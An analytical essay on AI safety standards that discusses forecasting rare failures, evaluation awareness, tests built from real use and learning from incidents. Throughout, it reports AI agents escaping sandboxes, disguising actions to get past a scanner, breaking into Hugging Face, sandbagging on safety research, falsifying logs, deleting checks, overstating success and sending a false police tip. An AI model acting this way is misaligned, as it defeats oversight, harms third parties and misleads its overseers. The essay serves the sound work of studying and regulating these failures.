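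Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁶ and the highest is 10⁻⁴. Going from one query in 100 to one in 1,000 has multiplied the exponent by two thirds, and a straight line in ψ means that every further tenfold increase does the same. The forecast for the worst of 10,000 queries is therefore about 0.2%, for 100,000 it is 1.7%, and for a million it is 6.5%. (This uses only two points, whereas the real method fits all ten.)

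Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 queries for each behaviour, made forecasts from small samples of them, and compared the forecasts with the worst query in much larger samples. The table shows their average errors on a logarithmic scale, converted into factors. An error factor of 10 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Behaviour | Models | Queries tested | Queries forecast | Average error factor |
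|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving one specific harmful answer about a chemical or biological substance | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | About 50 |
| Giving any useful instructions for making or using such a substance | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100 to 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | About 1.5 |
| Choosing to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere in multiple-choice questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | About 1.1 |

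The small errors in the last two rows are less impressive than they look because many of the probabilities were already high and could not rise above 100%. In the multiple-choice experiment, the factor was about 1.5 when no test query had raised the probability of the unwanted action above 50%.

In the first row, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that figure and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Larger tests helped. When the team forecast for 90,000 queries from a test of 900, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

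Forecasts made by fitting a line to the top ten scores were too low 34% of the time. When Jones and colleagues instead fitted a bell curve to all the scores, the forecasts were too low 72% of the time. The certification method in *Bounding the Black Box* may have the same problem, because it also uses a bell curve to extrapolate beyond the data, though it applies the curve to a different kind of score.

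A set of queries can be risky even if no single one is. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance of at least one such answer. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk. Their forecasts from 1,000 test queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

### Missing kinds of failure

The queries in those experiments came from one generator, so the test and the larger sample contained similar material. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the forecast on real user prompts to chatbots that were marked as toxic in the dataset, measuring the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one group of prompts, chosen to illustrate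 a large error, the forecast was about 60 times too low, even though it extended to only eight times as many prompts as the test.

They trace the error to three sources:

**Forecast error ≈ sampling noise + curvature − missing kinds**

A positive error means the forecast was too high. Sampling noise arises because the ten highest scores depend on which queries happened to be in the test. Curvature, where the scores don't follow a straight line, can make the forecast too high or too low. The last term arises when a rare and especially dangerous kind of query appears in use but not in the test, and it always makes the forecast too low.

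Schwarzer and Niekum built an example in which a model had to keep a password secret. Prompts that a computer had optimised to extract the password made up 0.32% of the total. A test of 44 prompts would contain none of these about 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 would contain at least one about 94% of the time. The test and the deployment drew on the same mix of prompts, but the common prompts carried too little information about the rare ones.

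All the methods in this section have some form of this weakness. A traffic simulator without ice cannot produce a crash on ice, whatever conditions the tester chooses. An unsafe version of a chatbot helps only if it tends to make the same harmful statements as the original, because a failure it rarely produces will be missing from most samples or get a very large weight when it does appear.

The methods also assume that the inputs do not adapt to the system. People who want a harmful answer will rephrase a request until it works, and then share the wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat any safeguards. Rewording one request to the model Phi-4 raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. An average over randomly chosen wordings is therefore a poor estimate of the risk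 from someone who keeps the wording that works best. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study adaptive users or changes in the kinds of queries people send. A developer who worries about deliberate attacks therefore also needs people to try to break the system.

### What a standard could accept

These estimates are better grounds for rejecting a system than for approving one. A high estimate from importance sampling is based on actual failures that a regulator can reproduce. A low estimate may mean that the system is safe, or that the search missed the failures.

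A standard could still accept a low estimate as partial evidence if the developer states what the estimate depends on, including the version of the system, the definition of failure, the source of the test cases and the amount of use it covers. DNV similarly says that the bound from its own method depends on a realistic simulator and an accurate picture of normal operation, and it wants assessors to be able to challenge both.

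The standard should also limit how far a forecast can extend beyond its test. Jones and colleagues expect their method to work for deployments too large to test, but they checked it only up to about 1,000 times the size of the test. On that evidence, a test of 1,000 queries could support a forecast for a million queries but not for a billion.

Within that range, the standard could require a margin based on past errors. If a method's earlier forecasts were usually within a factor of ten, the estimate would have to be at most a tenth of the permitted rate. A regulator concerned with catastrophic failures might also reasonably prefer a method that tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu found that their splitting method was usually more accurate when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, but the older method of recombining internal states could do better when they penalised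 underestimates heavily, because it tended to overestimate.

A developer can test a forecast on queries that were not used to make it. Suppose the developer predicts from early queries that one query in 50,000 will have an elicitation probability above 10%. A million later queries should then contain about 20 such queries, give or take four or five. If the developer finds 40, the forecast was too low, probably by a factor of about two. The developer should record the forecast before looking at the later queries, and measure them the same way as the early ones.

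One such comparison isn't enough, because the worst query in any batch depends partly on luck. Schwarzer and Niekum make several comparisons per batch by using several of its highest scores. In a batch of 100,000 queries, the highest score tests the forecast for 100,000 queries, the second-highest for 50,000, and the tenth-highest for 10,000. Repeating this for different behaviours and groups of users would show whether the forecasts are consistently too low. Jones and colleagues also suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment, as a warning that a system is approaching its first failure.

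Developers could also train systems to fail more predictably. Schwarzer and Niekum trained a small model to reduce the forecast's error, which cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. A gentler version of the training cut it by a factor of about three on the real toxic prompts. But a model trained on a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its answer than the score covers. The researchers checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer answers from a larger trained model and found no leaks, whereas the model without this training had leaked the password in 388. A standard that rewards predictable failures would need a similar check, based on a measurement not used in the training.

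## When test results hold in use

A low failure rate in testing is useful to a regulator only if the system also fails rarely in use. Inferring that from test results requires a generalisation that has itself been tested. Building codes have relied on such generalisations for decades, and one of them failed even though it fitted its evidence well.

### Concrete beams

Engineers can predict how much load a concrete beam will carry without breaking the beam itself. The builder makes small cylinders from the same concrete, and a laboratory crushes them after 28 days. A formula in the building code then gives the predicted load from the strength of the cylinders, the size of the beam and the steel inside it. The code also states which beams the formula covers, and researchers check the formula by breaking beams that were not used to derive it. A standard of this kind combines a measured property,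 a stated range of conditions, a predicted level of safety and a check on new cases.

In the 1960s, the American Concrete Institute adopted a formula for shear, the force that opens diagonal cracks near a beam's supports. The formula came mainly from laboratory beams little more than a foot deep. In *How Safe Are Our Large Reinforced Concrete Beams?* (1967), Gaspar Kani of the University of Toronto reported tests on beams up to about four feet deep. The deeper the beam, the lower the stress at which it failed, because deeper beams develop wider cracks and less force passes across a wide crack. The Institute's 2019 code added a correction for depth, which cuts the calculated shear strength of a ten-foot-deep beam by about 60%. (The correction applies to beams without enough steel stirrups, which largely prevent the problem.)

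Testing another thousand small beams would not have revealed the error. New test cases have to differ from the original ones in the same ways that real use will, and someone has to work out which differences matter.

### Birds and jet engines

In *When the Chick Hits the Fan* (2007), John Downer, a sociologist of technology, studied how engineers make that decision in tests where they fire dead birds into a running jet engine. Under current US rules, a large engine must take in one bird of roughly 4 to 8 pounds, depending on the engine's inlet size, without catching fire or throwing out dangerous debris.

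Bird-strike tests can't cover every bird at every speed, so a few birds have to represent the rest. Engineers disagree about how heavy those birds should be, how many to fire, how fast, and whether a farmed bird breaks up the same way as a wild one. An artificial bird of uniform density would make the test easier to repeat but might make it less like a real strike. Downer argues that more testing can't fully settle these disagreements, because someone would still have to judge how closely the new tests resembled flight.

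Experience can still show that a judgement was wrong. In January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 flew into a flock of Canada geese over New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. Each engine had taken in at least two geese weighing about 8 pounds each, but the engine's large-bird test had used one 4-pound bird. Investigators recovered the engines, identified the birds from their remains and compared the strike with the test. If an AI agent ignores a warning and nobody reads the log, nobody can compare that failure with the agent's tests.

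### What to require of a generalisation

Before a standard relies on a generalisation, it should pass four tests.

- **Held-out cases.** The generalisation should correctly predict cases that nobody used to develop it, preferably from a different source. Its authors should write the predictions down before they see the results.
- **A known mechanism.** Someone should be able to explain why the measured property leads to safety. The explanation of how cracks form in concrete also tells engineers which beams to worry about. This matters most when failures are rare, because a few hundred held-out cases may contain no failures at all.
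- **A stated range of validity.** The range should cover the system's version, users, tools and tasks, so that an inspector can tell when a system has left it.
- **A result that would refute it.** Without one agreed in advance, a developer can explain away any bad result as an unusual case.

The table compares the two engineering examples with the claim that an AI agent that respects warnings in a safety test will also respect them once deployed.

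| | Concrete beam | Jet engine | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured property | Crushing strength of sample cylinders | State of the engine after taking in a test bird | Share of test warnings the agent respects |
| Range of conditions | Types of concrete and sizes of beam | Weight, number and speed of birds | Kinds of task, tool and warning |
| Predicted safety | Load the beam can carry | Safe shutdown after a similar strike | Share of warnings it respects at work |
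| Check on fresh cases | Breaking new beams | Bird strikes in service | Comparable decisions in real use |

A gap of more than five percentage points between the test and real use might show that the test result does not hold. If agents respect about 70% of warnings in real use, a developer would need to review about 320 relevant decisions per model to measure that rate to within five points.

### Warnings in a test and at work

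In a study published by OpenAI, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a safety evaluation and in production (real use). The evaluation tested how an agent working through a long task responds to something like a warning or a restriction. The researchers compared the results with production decisions that tested "a comparable distinction", and defined the gap as the difference in success rates. The production cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

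All six models did worse in the test than in production. Infobae reports differences of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, so a claim that test scores predict real behaviour to within ten points would have been false for every model.

Most people had worried about the opposite error, that a model would recognise it was being tested and behave well only until the test was over. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. There was evidence for the worry. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on work at the testing organisation Apollo Research, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed a model's awareness and decreased when they induced it.

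The models in OpenAI's study mentioned in their reasoning that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of production cases. But awareness alone doesn't seem to have caused the gap. When Hsu and Arnesen told agents only that they were in an evaluation, performance didn't change significantly. When they told agents what the evaluation was measuring, performance shifted substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct.

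The wrong guess that Infobae describes, that the test was about resisting prompt injection, is understandable. In prompt injection, attackers plant instructions in a web page or file in the hope that an agent will follow them. Developers train agents to ignore such instructions, and a genuine warning in a file can look much the same. Agents that correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those that thought it was about resisting prompt injection and 46.1% overall.

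Other research suggests that a model's view of the test's purpose affects its behavior. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined Qwen3-32B, an open model, on a set of safety prompts. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often, depending on the experimental condition, when its reasoning treated the prompt as a test of ability rather than a test of its limits.

However, wrong guesses probably don't explain the whole gap. If every agent had done as well as those that guessed correctly, overall success in the test would have risen by about 15 points. The largest gap was much bigger than that, although the model with that gap may have guessed wrong more often.

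The matching could explain some of the rest. The researchers acknowledge that it is only approximate, and test designers tend to pick hard cases. Suppose agents respect 90% of easy warnings and 40% of hard ones, and four in five real warnings are easy. They would then respect 80% of warnings at work but only 40% on a test made up entirely of hard ones, even though they treat equally hard warnings the same way in both settings. A stronger comparison would have reviewers grade each case's difficulty without knowing whether it came from the test or from production, then compare cases of equal difficulty.

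The test made models look worse than they are, but by such different amounts that two models that behaved equally well at work could score 27 points apart, and a pass mark could reject one and accept the other. A regulator could correct for the error if it were the same for every model, for example by adding 20 points to each score. A developer might also raise a model's score by training it to recognise the test's objective, without making it any more careful at work.

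The results don't show that the models were safe in production, either. If the overall test figure gives each model equal weight, the agents mishandled an average of at least 16.5% of the comparable decisions there.

### What spoken awareness misses

Models have been able to recognise tests for some time. In a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, nine models and two human reviewers judged whether transcripts came from tests or real use (described in The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*). On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents. The models also mistook many real conversations for tests.

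The awareness rates in OpenAI's study count only what a model writes in its reasoning. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most of the open models it surveyed almost never mentioned a test, and warns that monitoring output will miss any awareness that a model acts on but does not express. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a 2026 review on the forum LessWrong, gives the recent example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which behaved as if it had recognised a test but showed no trace of this in its reasoning.

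According to Forkast, Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned alignment testing in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. This drop is hard to interpret because, as Apollo cautioned, the newer model might be less aware of tests, or its awareness might be less visible.

OpenAI had the same difficulty with its o3 model. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied metagaming, their term for a model's reasoning about how it might be graded or monitored. In a test of whether the model would falsify safety logs, the share of samples with metagaming fell from 54.9% late in capabilities training to 2.7% in the released model. Misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The training in between may have given the model better reasons to be honest, or taught it not to write down its reasoning about graders. The researchers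 could not yet tell which.

Evaluators therefore can't correct a score for test awareness. Discarding every sample in which a model mentions a test would leave in the samples where it recognizes the test without saying so. It might also remove the most suspicious cases, which a regulator most wants to know about.

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* surveys remedies for evaluation awareness, which include making tests more like deployment, limiting what a model learns about evaluations in training, and directly suppressing its awareness of being tested. But even when a model takes a test for real work, the results may not hold in use. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* gives the example of a test in which a model designs a company's security system. The test may not predict what the model will do if the company uses it in a different cybersecurity role.

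### Tests built from real use

Some developers now predict how a new model will behave by testing it on real conversations from earlier use. They remove the last reply from each conversation, have the new model write its own, and count how many of these are bad. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. Outside evaluators usually can't do it because the conversations are private, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024.

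They replayed about 100,000 of those conversations with five OpenAI models, graded the replies for 19 kinds of failure, and compared the failure rates this predicted with the models' actual rates in production. For the three newest models, the predictions were off by a factor of about three on average. A predicted rate of one in 1,000 would typically mean a true rate between one in 3,000 and one in 300. Across all the models, 95% of predictions were within a factor of about 11. These results are useful, given that the conversations were two to three years old and the failures ranged from common to extremely rare.

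The results also show where the method generalises poorly. Six of the 19 categories were closely tied to agents, such as misrepresenting completed work or lying about tool use, and for these the errors were about 37 times larger. Most WildChat conversations are short and involve no tools, which plausibly explains the difference. A standard could reasonably accept this method as rough evidence about ordinary chat but not about agents.

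Outsiders still need a developer's help to check such predictions, because the developer holds the production data. In November 2026, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described an arrangement in which staff from the independent research organisation would spend six weeks at OpenAI examining how well the company's internal alignment tests capture behaviours such as deception.

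Researchers can also measure failures in use directly instead of predicting them. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used an AI judge to look for misbehaviour in 8,600 real coding sessions. In a public dataset, agents seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of sessions, and seriously overstated their success in 1.8%. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. One group's failure rate can therefore be a poor guide to another's. The users, tasks and models may all have differed, so the comparison doesn't show that Transluce's staff use agents more safely.

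OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes a combination of fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which other AI agents search for failures. Infobae reports that these auditors found models using other people's credentials, deleting checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records. Such an audit can prove that a failure is possible, but it can't give the failure rate in use, because the auditors look for situations that cause failures.

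Even a test built from real conversations can be unrealistic. If a simulated tool returns something inconsistent with the rest of the conversation, the model may notice and change its behaviour. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic, too, now bases some tests on real internal transcripts, but acknowledges that its models may still recognise tests more often than its researchers can detect.

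### From one version to the next

Whether test results hold in use has to be checked again for every new version, because a relation that held for the previous version may break. This can happen quickly, even within a single model's development, as the o3 results show. During one part of o3's capabilities training, the share of samples on alignment tests that mentioned alignment testing rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also followed several tests from late in that training to the released model. Results on the log test improved dramatically, but misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8% in a test of whether the model would deliberately underperform, so improvement on one test did not carry over to the other.

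Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* discusses an experiment in which OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, some framed as safety research and others as capabilities research. Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. In most of the sessions where researchers first noticed the problem, Astra's reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform. The effect had not appeared in GPT-5.6 Sol, so a clean result for that model was not evidence that its successor would be free of the problem.

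A new model can also score about the same as its predecessor but behave differently. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it showed more signs of evaluation awareness and more often left known obstacles out of its reports, according to the OpenAI system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, and therefore takes a similar score as a sign that the model has got worse. That conclusion is too strong, because OpenAI's warnings study found that evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse. But developers do need to recheck whether the score predicts behaviour in use, because a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, according to OpenAI.

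Test results can still carry some information about how models behave in use. For each kind of failure, Sheahan and Carroll ranked models by how often it occurred in the replayed conversations and by how often it occurred in production. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Replaying old conversations also revealed a quirk specific to GPT-5.1, which pretended to search the web while using the search tool as a calculator. A fixed test can therefore help a developer notice that a new version is worse than the last, even if it can't accurately predict how often either will fail.

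A new version can also do things that no existing test covers. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes failures that pre-deployment tests had missed in a model built for long tasks. The company paused internal access and used the failures to build new tests before restoring limited access.

### Systems without stated limits

All these checks depend on knowing where people will use a system. David Manheim, who researches AI risk and policy, argues that a system without specified limits of use cannot be certified safe. The argument follows from how engineers use the word "safe", which is to mean safe within stated limits. A crane may be safe for loads up to ten tonnes, and an inspector who didn't know that limit couldn't judge whether the crane was safe. Makers of general-purpose AI models often sell them for almost any task. A tester can report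 how such a model did on certain tasks, but no set of tests can represent a use that nobody has described.

We license doctors and drivers without listing every situation they will meet, though a driving licence does have limits, such as the class of vehicle. Examiners also know a great deal about how people generalise. Someone who can stop at a red light in the rain can almost certainly do so in sunshine. Nobody has comparable knowledge of AI models, and the Astra experiment shows that describing the same task differently can change how well a model does it.

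A better reply is to certify uses rather than models. A hospital could certify an assistant that books appointments, with a fixed set of tools and a human to handle anything else, without certifying the underlying model. Waymo limits its service in a similar way, carrying passengers only within areas it has mapped in advance. Anyone who gives this reply largely accepts Manheim's argument and leaves certification to whoever deploys the system. The system must also be able to enforce these limits, because telling patients to use a chatbot only for appointments won't stop them from asking about chest pain.

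Developers could instead describe a general-purpose model's use statistically, by sampling what people ask of it. Deployment simulation does this reasonably well for chat. But the results support claims only about uses like those in the sample. The sample therefore sets an implicit limit in place of a written one, and that limit goes out of date as people find new uses. Sampling also provides little evidence about rare, dangerous requests, for which a tester would need the kind of extrapolation described earlier.

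Manheim's argument is convincing against an unqualified certificate of safety, but it doesn't rule out weaker claims, such as the claim that one version of a system fails less often than another on a stated set of tasks. A regulator can use these weaker claims without treating them as certificates.

### Repairing or withdrawing a generalisation

When a generalisation fails, a standard can narrow its range, add a condition to it, or stop relying on it.

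Narrowing a claim makes sense when the failures cluster in cases that are recognisable beforehand. Claims about the WildChat method can be narrowed by product type, because a regulator can tell whether a product is a chatbot or an agent before looking at its failure rate. Limiting a claim to "models that don't misread the test" would be useless, because nobody would know which models qualified until they had compared test results with production.

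Adding a condition requires a known mechanism. The concrete code's correction for depth works because engineers can measure depth and have broken enough large beams to know its effect. A model that Anthropic deliberately trained on faulty tasks offers a possible equivalent for AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, it cheated on graded tasks but refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet, unless a prompt told it that it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. A claim about that model's behaviour would have to specify whether it could see a grader, and testers would need to check its behaviour with and without one.

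If developers test the claim about warnings by telling the agent what the test measures, they learn how well it respects warnings after a reminder. The reminder raises its score, but nobody gives an agent one at work. It would be better to rewrite the test so that each warning clearly comes from someone entitled to give it, and then compare the results with production cases that were not used in the rewriting. Without those new cases, the developer might only have adjusted the test until it matched the old data.

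If the gap still varies widely between models after that, the standard should drop the claim and stop using the score to decide which models pass. The developer could keep running the test to detect sudden changes between versions. Until it had a better test, the developer would have to measure how often agents heed warnings in real use, and limit what an agent can do when it ignores one.

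## Turning incidents into revised rules

When test results don't predict how a system will behave in use, its makers have to learn from the failures that happen there. Commercial aviation has probably done this better than any other industry. In 1929 there were 51 fatal accidents on commercial planes, roughly one for every million miles flown, according to Downer (2017), in *Book Review*. At 100 miles an hour, a plausible speed for the time, that is one fatal accident every 10,000 hours. The critical systems of modern airliners run for more than a billion hours, on average, between failures that cause an accident. (The 1929 figure includes accidents from every cause, so the comparison is only a rough one.)

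### How airliners became reliable

Testing can't account for this improvement. To build a system that fails no more than once in 10,000 hours, engineers need tests and models that include everything likely to go wrong in that time, such as unusual conditions that corrode a part or an odd combination of inputs that crashes the software. As Downer explains in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, each tenfold improvement means including events that are ten times rarer. When the target is one failure in a billion hours, the events that matter include some that nobody has thought of, which engineers can't test for.

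Aircraft makers therefore tested and calculated what they could, and learned the rest from planes in service. Airliners flew enough hours for rare problems to appear. Investigators studied close calls as well as crashes, and companies accepted findings that they were at fault, which organisations tend to resist. Manufacturers also kept the basic design of their planes much the same for decades, and delayed or gave up new technologies that might have given them an advantage, so a lesson from one plane's failure usually applied to the next.

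This historical argument doesn't show how much each practice contributed. Better pilot training and air traffic control also made flying safer. But our confidence that airliners are this reliable has to come largely from their record in service.

Regulators can't fully turn these practices into rules. They can require more scrutiny for a new design than for a minor change to an old one, but someone has to judge which changes are minor. Boeing developed the 737 MAX as a new version of a plane from the 1960s and added software that could push the nose down automatically. Two MAX planes crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the software responded to faulty sensor readings.

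In January 2024 a panel blew off another 737 MAX in flight, apparently because someone had left out the bolts. Downer finds this more worrying than an obscure failure would be, because ordinary checks should catch missing bolts. He is wary of drawing large conclusions from a few cases, but he points out that the costly decisions that keep planes safe concern very small risks, so the effects of neglecting those decisions appear slowly. An accident record can therefore look good for years after safety practices have weakened.

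### Reactors and AI systems

Downer argues in *Rational Accidents* that aviation's practices transfer to other technologies much less easily than people assume. For example, the world has a little over 400 nuclear power reactors, which together run for less than 4 million hours a year. At that rate, they would need more than 250 years to accumulate a billion hours. They also come in many designs, so experience with one may not apply to another. Investigators studied the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima in great depth, but the three plants used three different kinds of reactor.

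The table compares both industries with AI on the conditions that made learning from service possible.

| Condition | Airliners | Nuclear reactors | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough use for rare failures to appear | Yes | No | Yes, for popular systems |
| Failures that people notice | Crashes are obvious | Major accidents are obvious | Often not |
| Full investigation | Usual, by independent bodies | Usual | Unusual, and mostly by the developer |
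| Designs that change slowly | Yes | Yes, but they vary between plants | No |

AI differs most from aviation in the last row. An airliner can stay in service for 25 years, whereas OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra within months, and Astra underperformed on safety research in a way that Sol had not. A light modification is also hard to define for a language model, because a small amount of further training can change how the model behaves on unrelated tasks.

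Developers have some advantages over aircraft makers. They can correct every copy of a model on the same day, although a flaw can also reach every copy that quickly. They can often rerun a failure from its log to see whether a new safeguard would have stopped it. Some parts of an AI system also change much more slowly than the model, including an agent's permissions, the sandbox (a closed environment) in which developers test it, and the logs they keep. Lessons from incidents will last longest if developers apply them to these parts. For example, a rule that agents under test may not reach live websites remains useful whichever model is being tested.

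### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's handling of its model built for long tasks, whose failures it turned into new tests, shows how a developer can go from a failure to a changed rule within weeks. Some staff had been using the model internally under monitoring. In one task, they told it to post its results from a public benchmark only to the company's Slack. Entrants were supposed to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, according to the benchmark's instructions. The model followed those instructions, spent an hour finding a way around its sandbox's restrictions, and published its work.

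Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions, so OpenAI's existing tests hadn't covered this kind of persistence. The company quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. In another task, a scanner blocked the model's attempt to recover other systems' private solutions, and the model disguised what it was doing to get past the scanner.

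OpenAI paused access while it built the new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also gave users a better view of what the model was doing. The most important change was probably a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. Many earlier safeguards had checked each action separately, but a series of acceptable actions can produce a result nobody would have approved.

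Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones, but it gives no numbers. The tasks also came from the deployment that had prompted the changes, so the test is weak evidence of whether the safeguards would catch new kinds of failure.

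OpenAI also reports no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. This would be stronger evidence if we knew how much staff had used the model. If they had run only 100 sessions, a failure rate of 3% would still be possible.

### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part (*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

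OpenAI announced its response on 18 August. It tightened sandboxes, network access and permissions across its research systems, and expanded automated monitoring of its models' reasoning and tool use, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is a false alarm, they must now halt the process that caused it. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold, and said it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it requires at each level of capability. It considered the framework, written mostly in December 2023, out of date for models that can hack on their own.

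The 30-minute limit is an example of a rule that doesn't depend on outcome data, since it tells staff what to do when they are unsure. It also removes the temptation to let a valuable run continue while people argue about an alert.

OpenAI announced the changes while its formal review was still pending, eight days before outside investigators published their reports. A company should close an obvious gap without waiting for a final report, but it should check its emergency measures against the report once it has one. Aviation authorities similarly ground a type of plane first and revise its design rules after the investigation.

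eWeek gives an estimate of the cost, about 20% more computing power for the workloads that OpenAI monitors, but no measurement of the benefit. Measuring it would be harder than it sounds, because better monitoring reveals more failures. Suppose agents leave their sandboxes 100 times a month and staff notice ten of those escapes. The company then halves the number of escapes to 50 and installs a monitor that catches 80% of them. Recorded escapes rise from 10 to 40, and the change looks like a failure.

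The company could avoid this mistake by running the new monitor on logs from before the change, much as Anthropic has searched past transcripts for actions it had missed. The detection probability would then be the same in both periods. The company would also need to record the number of sessions in each.

Even with good exposure data, a modest improvement can be hard to confirm. Pan and colleagues estimated that Waymo's disengagement rate fell by about 2% a month during the two years of California road tests. After they accounted for the way disengagements cluster, the data were compatible with anything from a fall of about 70% over the two years to a rise of about 30%. Without that correction, the data had looked like weak evidence of improvement. A developer with three escapes and no count of sessions has almost no chance of measuring the effect of a new rule from incidents alone.

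### What companies have to report

A developer's lessons help others only if it shares them. Laws in Europe and the United States now require some reports, and the table summarises the main definitions as Sidhu and colleagues describe them. (A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model.)

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Events that require a report | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury from stolen or altered weights; death or injury from loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk |
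| Can a report be due before anyone is hurt? | Generally no, though a breach of rights may count | Only for deception |
| Deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses California's definition. An earlier version would have tied reports to much larger harms, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. The Act takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

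The European deadlines in the table apply to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes AI used in hiring and medical devices. The European Union has postponed the duties for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). Makers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet it.

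### The White House statement

In the United States, federal policy relied on voluntary commitments until October 2026. At the end of September, six technology companies signed an accord on internal checks and outside audits that President Trump called "morally binding", as reported in CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. A few days later he created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.)

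On 9 October, the task force issued its statement on reporting, after Anthropic told the government what its models had done during testing. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that one model had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form but found the real one when the copy failed to load.

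Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, claiming to remember someone who matched the description. According to *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία*, on the Greek news site Reporter.gr, Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not specifically forbidden it to submit forms. Anthropic has since built tools that block such submissions, and Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police* reports that it also restricted internet access during testing. Restricting access is more reliable than listing forbidden actions, because a list will always leave something out.

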